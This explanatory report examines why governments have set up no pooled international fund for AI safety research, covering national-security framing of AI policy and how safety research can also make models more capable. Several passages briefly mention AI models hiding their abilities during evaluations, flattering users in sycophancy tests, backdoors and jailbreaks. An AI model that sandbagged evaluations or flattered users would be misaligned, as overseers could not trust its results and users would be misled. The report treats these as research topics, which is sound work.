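# National security, secrecy and the missing international money for AI safety research

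## What is missing from international AI safety funding, and why might it be missing?

AI safety research is technical work to make AI systems behave as intended and to detect and limit the harm they could do. Governments pay for some of it, mainly at home and through national institutes. They have agreed since 2023 that the dangers cross borders, yet they have set up no large common fund. They may not want shared research because they see AI as a strategic asset and fear helping a rival. Or they may want it, but each hopes another government will pay.

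Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union reached the agreement at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they described many AI risks as "inherently international in nature" and best met through cooperation. They warned of serious, even catastrophic, harm from the most capable systems. They also resolved to support an international network of scientific research on the safety of those systems, but they set no budget for it and named no fund.

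Three years later, that gap still seems to exist. One web search and four searches of English-language news, covering July to 1 December 2026, found no intergovernmental fund for AI safety research. They did not cover the budget documents of the EU's research programme, the G7 or the United Nations, so any of those could contain a modest budget line, though a large new fund would be harder to miss. In October 2026, a commentary by Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr still listed pooled resources for safety research institutions among the things governments could do, according to the summary in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026).

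### What would count as a pooled fund

A pooled fund combines money from several governments under common rules and spends it on an agreed purpose, whichever country the researchers work in. Conservation has something close to this in the Global Biodiversity Framework Fund. allAfrica's *CBD COP17* reports that 14 national and two sub-national governments have committed $446 million to the fund since its launch in August 2023, and that $362.1 million of this has been allotted to 82 projects across 87 countries. A similar fund for AI safety would let a dozen governments contribute and research teams in cities such as Nairobi or Seoul apply for grants.

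Such a team might work on a familiar kind of safety research, training methods that use people's ratings of a model's answers to steer the model towards what people want. It might also run evaluations, which test what an AI system can do or tends to do. An evaluation might test, for example, whether a model gives a novice usable help with a chemical weapon. That evaluation is dual-use, meaning usable for both protective and harmful ends, because an attacker could learn from the questions and answers that expose the danger.

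A public good is available to everyone, whether or not they pay for it, and one person's use of it leaves no less for others. For example, if one country publishes a reliable way to stop AI systems from copying themselves without human approval, every other country can adopt the method without using it up. A government that adopts it without helping to pay for it is free-riding. Safety research is a public good only while its results are open, because a government that classifies a result can keep others from using it.

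### Cooperation without a common purse

States can do a good deal together before any money changes hands. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, use "coordination" for parties that acknowledge shared views or pursue common goals independently and in parallel. Their example is the Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which ministers from 27 nations and the EU affirmed a shared intent about how to develop and use AI without starting a joint effort to act on it. "Collaboration" is their word for parties that pursue shared goals jointly, as the US and UK AI safety institutes did in a joint testing exercise. (An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI and studies its risks.)

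Two institutes can test the same model side by side without pooling money. Each pays its own staff from its own budget, and either can stop whenever it likes. To join a pooled fund, a government has to give up some control over where its money goes and who learns from the work.

The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) commits its signatories to cooperate on AI safety but does not include a common research fund. Nine countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies signed it on 9 November 2026. They agreed to a common framework for evaluation and risk management, to accountability for everyone who builds or deploys AI, and to sharing information about incidents. They also agreed to publish their evaluation findings in a standard format and to create a public repository.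 The promise to publish covers only "non-sensitive" findings, which leaves out whatever a signatory judges too dangerous to share. The United States and China had not signed, as BetaKit reported in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

Other initiatives of 2026 follow a similar pattern. The Paris Peace Forum (2026) proposed a joint research roadmap for AI and cybersecurity to guide public and philanthropic funding towards shared goals, though funders who follow it would still spend their own money. Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries proposed common safety protocols, independent evaluations and an international agency, according to IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, which does not mention a research fund in its account of the proposal. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026)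 describes a 40-member scientific panel, a first Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a new commission on access to AI at the United Nations, but does not describe any of them as funding research. Around the start of December the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that no country could meet these challenges alone. He offered new international standards and the expertise of Britain's own institute, according to El Balad's report, *كارني يرحب بمبادرة رئيس الوزراء البريطاني لتعزيز التعاون الدولي بشأن الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

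Governments have sometimes funded this work jointly, and the closest case to a pooled fund is a grant from Canada and Germany. On 16 September 2026 LawZero (2026), a Montreal organisation founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, announced up to C$300 million from the two countries for "Scientist AI", a system designed to reason transparently without goals of its own and to act as a guardrail for other systems. Canada is contributing C$150 million and Germany €100 million (a little over C$160 million), according to the Polish broadcaster TVN24 in *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*.

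That is serious money for safety, but it goes to a single organisation, so the team in Nairobi has nothing to apply for. Both donors will also see activity at home, since LawZero plans an office in Berlin and computing infrastructure in Canada. The ministers defended the grant in national terms. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, spoke of "strengthening Canada's sovereign AI capacity", and his German counterpart, Karsten Wildberger, of technological sovereignty. Those quotations suggest that governments will fund safety work across a border when it also builds something they can call their own, but they are little help in judging whether the same governments would pay into a shared fund that isn't tied to any country.

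Two other sums are easy to mistake for the missing fund. The UK-led Alignment Project, which had more than £27 million in February 2026 according to Republic World (2026), explicitly aims at safety, but it is far smaller and draws on companies as well as public bodies. The Quad (the United States, India, Japan and Australia) announced more than $85 million in October 2026, but its purpose is wider access to AI in the Indo-Pacific, according to The Tribune's *Quad unveils $85 million trusted AI initiative*.

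### Two explanations for the same refusal

The demand-side explanation holds that pooled money is missing because governments place little or negative value on shared safety research. It needs three premises:

1. Governments treat advanced AI as a strategic asset, so they care about relative gains: how much they gain compared with a rival, and not only whether they gain.
2. Shared safety research would give a rival something useful.
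3. Governments judge that this loss cancels most or all of the safety they would get in return.

The agreements governments sign give some support to the first premise. In mid-November 2026, the United States and nine partners adopted the San Francisco Declaration, which treats economic security as fundamental to national security and aims to protect the sensitive technologies behind advanced AI, as Anews reported in *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). Japan and the United Kingdom signed both this and the Paris declaration within about a week. A government can evidently regard AI as both a shared danger and an asset to guard without seeing a contradiction.

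On the second premise, Bucknall and colleagues describe several ways help could reach a rival. One is capability spillover, where safety research also makes AI systems more capable. Their example is the training on human ratings mentioned above, which also improved the models' performance. A rival could also gain skills or resources through the joint work itself. Evaluations that touch on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons could leak national secrets, and a hostile partner could plant a backdoor in jointly built software. The size of these risks depends on the research in question, so most of the argument rests on the third premise.

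The burden-sharing explanation starts from the opposite assumption about what governments want. It needs only two premises:

1. Governments value the results of shared safety research at more than their share of the cost.
2. Each would receive most of the benefit without paying, and nobody can make it pay.

If both hold, every government waits for the others and the fund never starts. *Can India bell the AI cat?*, a column by Gopal and Manjunath, uses the fable of the mice who all want a bell on the cat, though none will hang it. The column is more about safety rules than research money, and it doesn't fit neatly under one explanation. It describes each superpower as waiting for the other, much like the mice. It also suggests that China's president, Xi Jinping, may see regulation as a way to lock in the American lead, which is a worry about relative gains.

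A hypothetical case shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell the two apart. Ten governments discuss a fund that would spend €500 million a year, with each contributing €50 million. One government estimates that the research would prevent €120 million a year in harm to its own country. The fund would publish everything, and for simplicity, the benefit is proportional to the spending.

Suppose the government has no security worries. If all ten governments pay, it makes a net gain of €70 million. If it stays out while the other nine pay, the fund shrinks to €450 million, but the government still gets €108 million of benefit without paying anything, which is €38 million better than paying. The other nine face the same choice, so all ten stay out and each forgoes the €70 million gain.

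Suppose the same government has a worried defence ministry, which estimates the damage from leaks and a rival's gains at €150 million a year. The fund is then worth minus €30 million to the country, even before counting its contribution. The government would prefer that the fund did not exist, so cutting its contribution to zero would not win its support.

In both cases the minister praises international cooperation, declines to contribute and gives the national institute slightly more money. An offer of free membership would distinguish them, because a government that only wanted to save its €50 million would accept, while one that feared leaks would still decline.

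Real governments may well weigh security worries and the chance to free-ride at the same time. If the defence ministry put the damage at €60 million instead, the fund would still be worth €60 million a year to the country, €10 million more than its contribution. The government would only just want the fund, and it would be as tempted to let others pay as any free-rider with little to lose. So evidence of either motive does not by itself rule out the other.

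### Other candidates

Four simpler explanations are also available.

- Some leaders doubt the risk: Donald Trump has called AI's safety risks a "hoax", as Gopal and Manjunath note.
- Budgets are tight, and research on future harms competes with hospitals and defence.
- Governments may believe that companies should pay, a view that fits the "particularly strong responsibility" which the Bletchley participants assigned to developers of the most advanced systems.
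- Three years may be too short a time to agree on a fund and build it.

Governments found $446 million for the biodiversity fund over almost exactly the period since Bletchley, so neither tight budgets nor lack of time made a pooled fund impossible. The comparison is imperfect because that fund had an existing treaty behind it, the Convention on Biological Diversity, and AI safety research has no comparable treaty framework. Britain's own spending is also evidence against a simple shortage of money. The government committed £100 million to one new laboratory, according to Engadget's *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab*. Time may matter in another way. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress may become politically feasible only in a crisis, when the consequences of inaction are too serious to ignore.

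Companies do have a pooled fund, the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, which dates from October 2023 and combines money from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic partners. It totals a little over $10 million, less than a tenth of what Canada and Germany promised LawZero. If governments are leaving the job to industry, this fund is too small to replace a large public one.

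The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. The invented government with no security worries would agree to pay if the fund started only when all ten members paid, because refusing would then cost it the whole €70 million. A fairer formula, with richer countries paying more, might also help. Neither change would persuade the government with the nervous defence ministry, which does not want the product at any price. To bring that government in, the negotiators would have to make the fund pay for work that reveals less. Bucknall and colleagues think such work may exist, and point to shared safety protocols and methods for verifying what others are doing with AI.

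## How did governments come to treat AI safety as a national-security matter?

In the invented case, the worried defence ministry could turn its government against the fund only because it had a say in the decision. Science ministries usually handle research money, and they expect the researchers they pay to publish. A theory called securitisation explains how an issue can pass from ministries like these to defence and intelligence officials.

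Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Someone with authority, often a political leader, declares that a danger threatens the survival of something people value, such as the state. If the audience accepts this, the issue is securitised, and the government can take steps that people would normally reject, such as emergency spending or unusual secrecy. The declaration alone is only a "securitising move", because the audience may reject it. An issue can be securitised whether or not the danger is real, so a government may securitise something harmless while neglecting something deadly.

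Suppose researchers in Paris and Seoul apply together to the French government for €2 million to find out whether AI models can hide their abilities during an evaluation. A science ministry would ask other researchers to review the proposal, fund it from its research budget and expect the team to publish the results in a journal. If the government has already declared deceptive AI a threat to the nation, security officials may vet the team, classify the methods and decide that a French defence laboratory should do the same research alone, which would exclude the researchers in Seoul.

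Governments have rarely gone that far with AI. Most changes since 2024 have been voluntary tests, new mandates and new people in charge, all within ordinary politics. The looser term "national-security framing" fits these changes better. It means treating AI chiefly as a matter of state power, threat and defence, so that security officials and rules shape AI policy.

### The United States

The American shift began before Donald Trump returned to office. In October 2024 President Joe Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It made the AI Safety Institute, a civilian body in the Commerce Department, AI companies' main government contact for voluntary testing of advanced models. The institute would run unclassified tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and systems that act on their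 own. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, would build classified tests for cyberattacks, and the Energy Department would do the same for nuclear and radiological risks.

Biden also told eight departments and agencies, from the Pentagon to the National Science Foundation, to prioritise research on AI safety and trustworthiness. One suggested topic was interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. One of the policy's three objectives was international governance, which built on the summits at Bletchley and Seoul, according to the R Street Institute's *Cybersecurity Implications of the First-Ever U.S. National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence*.

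The same White House memorandum lists research collaborations, along with investment schemes, insiders and hacking, among the ways foreign competitors have obtained American scientific knowledge. So Biden's officials wanted international cooperation on AI safety but also saw joint research as a way to lose secrets. That concern would trouble anyone designing a pooled fund.

In June 2025, Trump's administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It stayed inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Under the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), it remained the companies' first point of contact and kept its voluntary agreements and unclassified tests. But the statement narrowed its focus to "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity,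 biosecurity and chemical weapons. Biden's list had also included system autonomy, and he had told testers to consider privacy, discrimination and free expression where appropriate.

The bigger additions concerned other countries. CAISI now had to assess adversaries' AI systems, look for backdoors in them and follow the state of international competition. It also had to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and help ensure American dominance of international AI standards. Just over six months earlier, when it was still the AI Safety Institute, it had hosted a meeting in San Francisco, the first of an international network of such institutes.

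Opinions differed on how much had changed. A statement in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness. The task list partly supports both views. Testing continued much as before, but the institute, which had helped to bring other countries together, now had orders to compete with them over the rules.

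In July 2025 the administration published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*. Its three pillars were innovation, American infrastructure and leadership in international AI diplomacy, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). The plan gave CAISI the job of evaluating the most advanced systems for national-security risks. It also proposed a research programme on interpretability, robustness against attack and methods for keeping AI systems under control. This is AI safety research, but the plan put the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, in the lead, with CAISI and the National Science Foundation as partners.

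FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that the plan also led NIST to drop "safety" from the name of its consortium of about 280 outside organisations. Even so, the consortium's new task groups include one on risks and impacts and another on chemical and biological security.

Until the spring of 2026, the administration had mostly left AI companies alone. In May, CAISI expanded its voluntary testing by agreeing with Google, Microsoft and xAI to examine their models before release, according to ABC Color's *EE.UU. acuerda con Google, Microsoft y xAI revisar sus modelos de IA* (2026). Both ABC Color and Expansión's *Trump impone el "filtro" del gobierno* (2026) present Anthropic's Mythos model as the apparent cause, without confirmation from the government. Anthropic had withheld Mythos from the public because it was so good at finding weaknesses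 in software. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, said the work was needed to understand what advanced AI means for national security.

On 21 May, Trump declined to sign an executive order on testing AI models and told reporters that the United States was leading China and "everybody" (San Mateo Daily Journal, *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models*). He said he didn't want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead" (binarybreakaway, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, 2026). He signed a new version on 2 June. It gave the government 30 days to review a model, down from 90 in the earlier draft (Taft, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*).

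Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the NSA uses a classified benchmark of cyberattack capabilities to decide which models are powerful enough to need this review. The Commerce Department and NIST have only a consulting role. Developers can decline the review, and the order rules out any compulsory licence. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls this the administration's first direct engagement with testing before release, although CAISI already had its own testing agreements with companies. The order was new in letting an intelligence agency decide which models need review.

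Three days later Trump replaced Biden's memorandum with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He addressed it to 15 officials but none from the Commerce Department, which Biden had included. The memorandum never uses the word "safety", but it requires agencies to prioritise research that makes AI reliable, robust, "steerable" and "controllable". It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues a given set of objectives. This is close to the aim of alignment research, the part of AI safety research that tries to make a system pursue what its developers and users intend. But the research must serve "mission requirements", which in practice means the needs of soldiers and intelligence officers.

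Trump's White House also told the director of national intelligence to collect information on foreign AI, including foreign "AI governance and policies" that threaten American security or competitiveness. The State Department would share the findings with allies where appropriate. Biden, by contrast, had wanted to shape foreign AI policies together with partners.

Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change from Biden's policy to Trump's as a shift from caution first to speed first. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, Vinh Nguyen, once the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, contrasts Biden's reliance on a civilian standards body and shared international norms with Trump's decision to bring testing in-house. Michael Horowitz, formerly of the Pentagon, disagrees in the same piece and sees more continuity than change, since both presidents wanted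 humans in the chain of command to answer for how the military uses AI.

Nguyen's contrast comes partly from comparing the testing of AI that security agencies use with the testing of commercial models. Biden had already left security agencies to do their own testing of the AI they planned to use, and Trump's memorandum mainly concerns such AI. CAISI kept its mandate to test commercial models. But when Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum, he also withdrew the order for eight agencies to prioritise safety research. The new instruction covers only the research that a mission needs.

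In early October 2026 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, named after his preferred term for AI. Its task is to coordinate the federal government so that America keeps its lead, according to the Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it. The other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. They answer directly to Trump and his chief of staff.

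By then CAISI had become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, under the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays a report by The Information. In November, two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The AP story, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), adds that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

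This last change may have more to do with control than with security. A White House official told The Information that the move was made because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department, and one of the two new bosses runs a science office. The centre's leadership had also been unsettled. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one director lost the job within days of his appointment in April, and that his successor, Fall, resigned after about three months.

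### Britain, China and the European Union

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, though the institute's research changed less than its name. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference. The government's announcement emphasised weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The government also created a team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the Home Office, and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute stayed in the science and technology department, and Kyle insisted that its work would not change.

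The institute's later work largely bears him out. Even with "security" in the institute's name, the research agenda it published that spring still covered alignment and AI systems that escape human control. The institute went on to lead one of the few international efforts to pay for alignment research, the Alignment Project, which it launched in July 2025 with partners including its Canadian counterpart.

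In domestic policy, Chinese leaders treat AI safety as part of national security, but they object when other countries cite security as a reason to exclude China. The Chinese term *anquan* means both safety and security. The national-security chapter of the Communist Party Central Committee's July 2024 decision on reform calls for a system of AI safety oversight, near passages on food safety and biosecurity. China's official Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 calls for international cooperation and opposes "exclusive groups" that keep other countries from developing AI.

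The European Union has kept AI safety and national security further apart, partly because its treaties leave national security to the member states. The AI Act of 2024 mainly regulates products on the common market, and it exempts systems used only for military, defence or national-security purposes. A civilian office in the European Commission supervises the most capable general-purpose models. However, the 2021 regulation that established Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, allows the Commission to limit some calls for proposals to organisations from certain countries to protect the Union's strategic assets, interests, autonomy or security. The Commission could use that rule to exclude a team in Nairobi from an AI safety programme, even if no EU official had called AI a military matter.

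### Does security language weaken safety work or pay for it?

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, think the security argument makes AI less safe. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) begins with Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later devised some of the first methods for deciding how much risk a society should accept. He proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, roughly in line with the risks of everyday life. Starr thought that in a democracy experts should measure the risk and society should choose the limit.

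Khlaaf and Myers West argue that in AI, the companies and "AI safety" organisations do both jobs, and cite a race with China to justify weaker limits. The change is hard to see because AI developers use familiar terms such as "safety case" much more loosely than engineers who build aircraft or reactors, for whom they mean demanding forms of proof. If the armed forces adopt AI on that basis, the unreliable systems will give adversaries more weaknesses to exploit, and the attempt to stay ahead of China could leave the United States less secure.

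Some of the events of 2026 fit this account. Trump worried about the American lead, and the review period fell from 90 days to 30. His memorandum directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The Electronic Privacy Information Center complained in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum gives only token attention to civil liberties. But the order created a classified benchmark and a review before release, whereas developers had previously dealt only with a small civilian centre. The standard was weaker than the one in the first draft but went further than what had existed in April.

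Starr's work also complicates the argument, because he worked out his limits during a nuclear arms race. Khlaaf and Myers West acknowledge this, but answer that elected representatives and regulators helped set the limits for nuclear systems. If they are right, rivalry does not have to lower standards, and a lot depends on who sets them.

The reply to their objection is that the security argument gets safety work onto the agenda of people who would otherwise ignore it. It may be the only argument that works with President Trump. He has called the dangers of AI a hoax, yet his administration expanded its testing of models before release once one of them looked like a threat to the country's computer systems. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy* describes his approach as governing AI mainly through cybersecurity, national security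 and procurement, without a regulatory regime.

Funding has followed more slowly. Some people told the Associated Press that closer ties to Trump could bring CAISSI more prominence and perhaps more funding, but its allocation was still $10 million a year in November. The June order did direct budget officials to look for existing grant programmes that could support AI tools for finding software vulnerabilities. Britain's £100 million laboratory for AI and biosecurity suggests that a government can find large sums when the danger resembles one it already defends against. Research on how models acquire the wrong goals is harder to justify on those grounds, although the Alignment Project shows that it is possible.

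### From framing to funding

The argument that this framing keeps governments out of a pooled fund runs in four steps:

1. Governments see advanced AI as a strategic asset.
2. They therefore care about relative gains.
3. They therefore prefer safety work that they control themselves.
4. They therefore decline to pay into a pooled fund.

The first step is well supported for the United States. Biden and Trump disagreed about much of AI policy, but both said in formal directives that they wanted to preserve an American lead. The evidence is thinner for the other governments, though the Canadian and German ministers' talk of sovereign AI suggests a similar aim.

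Trump's remark about the lead over China and "everybody" is good evidence for the second step. But it concerned a domestic testing rule, so it shows that he weighs safety measures against the American lead, not what he thinks of joint research. Biden's warning about foreign competitors using research collaborations is more relevant to that question. It gives the United States a reason to keep China out of a fund, but much less reason to refuse one with Canada or Japan. The White House argued in the same memorandum that American leadership would help "like-minded entities" reduce the risks of AI together, and it wanted "trusted international collaborators" to be among those who could use publicly supported computing power for research.

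DARPA's leading role in the Action Plan and the "mission requirements" in Trump's memorandum support the third step. Britain is a counterexample, because it gave its institute a security name and kept it under national control but still had it raise money with partners abroad for alignment research. Other governments could presumably do the same, so a security label does not by itself prevent international funding.

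There is no direct evidence for the fourth step. The Commerce Department's 2025 statement and the two directives of June 2026 show what American officials wanted to protect and whom they put in charge, but they don't mention a pooled fund. It is a reasonable guess, but only a guess, that an administration that gathers intelligence on foreign AI policies would hesitate to finance foreign AI research through such a fund.

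The timing is a problem for this argument too. Between the Bletchley summit in November 2023 and Trump's return to office in January 2025, the United States had an AI Safety Institute, a president who favoured international governance and a policy of supporting safety research. Britain's institute still had its old name. If the later hardening of American policy was the main obstacle, those fourteen months were the best chance for a fund, yet no government created one. Defenders can answer that security worries already existed. Washington had restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, and Biden's officials were wary of research collaborations. That answer preserves the argument, but it also means that the renamings and directives of 2025 and 2026 explain little about why the money was missing in the first place.

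American policy also does not explain other governments' choices. Canada, France, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom could start a fund without the United States, which would avoid some of the rivalries that worry security officials. Showing that security concerns stopped them would require something like the record of a budget meeting in which a government wanted to join, its security officials objected and the money went to a national programme instead. A minister's public refusal on security grounds would also help. A record of finance officials asking why their country should pay before the others did would instead strengthen the burden-sharing explanation.

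## Does AI safety research also make AI more capable?

A security official who wanted to block shared funding for AI safety research could cite capability spillover, the risk that safety research also makes AI more capable. This is the objection most specific to AI. If a shared fund paid for a method that made models more honest and also better at writing software, every rival that read the results would gain both improvements.

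RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation, describes three ways safety research can make AI more capable. Some safety methods improve a model directly, some safety tests can be reused as training tools, and some discoveries about how models work help engineers build better ones. The evidence for direct improvement is much stronger than for the other two.

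### Training on human ratings

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training on people's ratings mentioned at the start, addresses a problem in how developers build language models. A model first learns to predict the next word in huge amounts of internet text, which gives it a lot of knowledge but doesn't train it to be helpful. Given the question "What is the capital of Kenya?", it may respond with "What is the capital of Ghana?", because quiz questions often come in lists.

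A team at OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3, the company's language model of 2020, into a family of models named InstructGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. The contractors ranked several answers to each request from best to worst. The researchers used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer.
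3. The model from the first step answered further requests, the reward model scored its answers, and the training adjusted it to earn higher scores.

The spillover comes from the rankings. Suppose a contractor compares two answers about whether two medicines are safe to take together. One is muddled and cites a study that doesn't exist, while the other is clear and correct. She prefers the second because it is honest and useful, but her ranking records only that she prefers it. The reward model learns to favour both qualities, and training then pushes the language model towards both.

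The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the models were the same size, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. The safety gains were less consistent. On tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, but it did not improve significantly on two tests of bias.

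RLHF also made the models worse on some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues call this loss an "alignment tax", and they greatly reduced it by mixing some of the original next-word training back in. So RLHF mostly made GPT-3's existing abilities easier to use.

That is little comfort to a defence ministry, because a rival gains something when its model starts following its officers' instructions, even if the training adds nothing to the model's knowledge. RLHF also works for whatever values the raters hold. RAND points out that it can train a model to respect freedom and equality or to follow Chinese Communist Party ideology.

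Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a precedent because it was alignment research that produced a much better product. RLHF is already public, so no future fund could leak it.

### Turning a test into a training tool

RAND's example of reuse is an evaluation of how well an AI system can help with offensive cyber operations. Suppose a fund pays for 200 deliberately flawed programs and a scorer that records whether a model has broken into each one. A safety institute runs the test once and reports that a model succeeded 30 times. A rival's laboratory runs the same test, unchanged, thousands of times and rewards its own model for every success, so the model gets better at breaking into software.

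RAND argues this from the nature of such tests and does not report an experiment. The closest experiment, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), used safety tests. AI agents trained small models to score better on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) for problems such as deception. The agents knew the names of the benchmarks and saw the scores, but never saw the questions. The scores rose on all ten problems they worked on. An evaluation can apparently guide training even when its questions stay secret, as long as the developer can keep submitting models and seeing the results. It is reasonable to infer that cyber skills would respond in the same way.

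The methods for running a test can be useful too. To find out how much harm a model could do, an evaluator has to get it to perform as well as it can. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step". This instruction significantly improved models' results on many tasks, and some developers now build it into their reasoning models. A government that shares such techniques may be showing a rival how to get more from the rival's existing models.

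How much the rival gains depends on what it could do alone. A shared cyber test mainly saves time for a country with experienced hackers, who can write their own, so it would help a country without them more.

### Discoveries about how models work

Interpretability research can help engineers because it shows which parts of a model produce its abilities. In a well-known example, a language model shown the sequence A B C A B tends to predict C. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, explains how a small model does this with two attention heads, components that let the model look back at earlier text.

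At each position, one head records which symbol came just before, so the position of C records that B preceded it. When the model reaches the second B, another head, the induction head, locates the position that recorded a preceding B. That position holds C, so the model predicts C. Researchers tested this account by switching off heads, and found that the small model relied on induction heads to learn from the text in front of it.

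Work on induction heads was of practical use to engineers who want models that need less computation. Attention takes a lot of computation because a standard model compares every piece of a text with the pieces before it, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the work. Engineers designing a more efficient model need to know which abilities it must keep, and the work on induction heads suggested that one is looking up something from earlier in the text. A quick test of this ability is associative recall, in which a tester shows the model pairs such as "k 4, m 7, p 2", then gives it "m" and checks whether it answers "7".

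*Hyena Hierarchy* (2023) introduced a design that replaces attention with long convolutions, which combine information across a text with less computation. Its designers tested their ideas on associative recall and similar tasks, and named interpretability as one of three inspirations for those tasks. *Zoology* (2023), a study of recall in efficient models, uses the term "mechanistic design" for building new architectures from such findings. *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (2025) still used associative recall to compare Hyena and a newer design, Mamba, with attention.

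It is hard to measure how much safety research has contributed to AI capabilities. *Zoology* traces associative recall to work on neural networks in 1969, so engineers could have used it without interpretability research. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024), a brief on unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts, says only that interpretability "seems to have contributed" to models that handle longer texts. RAND finds "a few cases" of this kind.

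Even a few cases of safety research making AI more capable could matter, because a discovery published to everyone can help one side more than the other. More efficient designs are no safer, as RAND notes, but they help developers who are short of computing power, including Chinese companies that cannot buy the best American chips.

### Do more capable models score better on safety?

These cases show that spillover happens but not how often. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared many models to examine whether those that do well on safety benchmarks are simply the more capable ones.

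The researchers collected 26 chat models' scores on a dozen tests of general ability, such as mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense. They used a statistical method called principal component analysis to reduce these to one capability score per model, which captured about 71% of the variation. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and measured the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. They counted any correlation below 0.4 as low.

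| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Moral knowledge | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Expert science questions, used in research on supervising AI | GPQA | 0.78 |
| Treating groups equally in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| Resisting automated jailbreaks, which trick a model into harmful answers | GCG | −0.28 |
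| Avoiding bias when the facts are unclear | BBQ Ambiguous | −0.37 |
| Not repeating the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for cyberattacks | WMDP | −0.86 |

Higher scores mean safer behaviour in every row. Around half of the benchmarks in the study were closely tied to capability. More capable models knew more about ethics, but they were more likely to flatter the user and knew more that could help an attacker.

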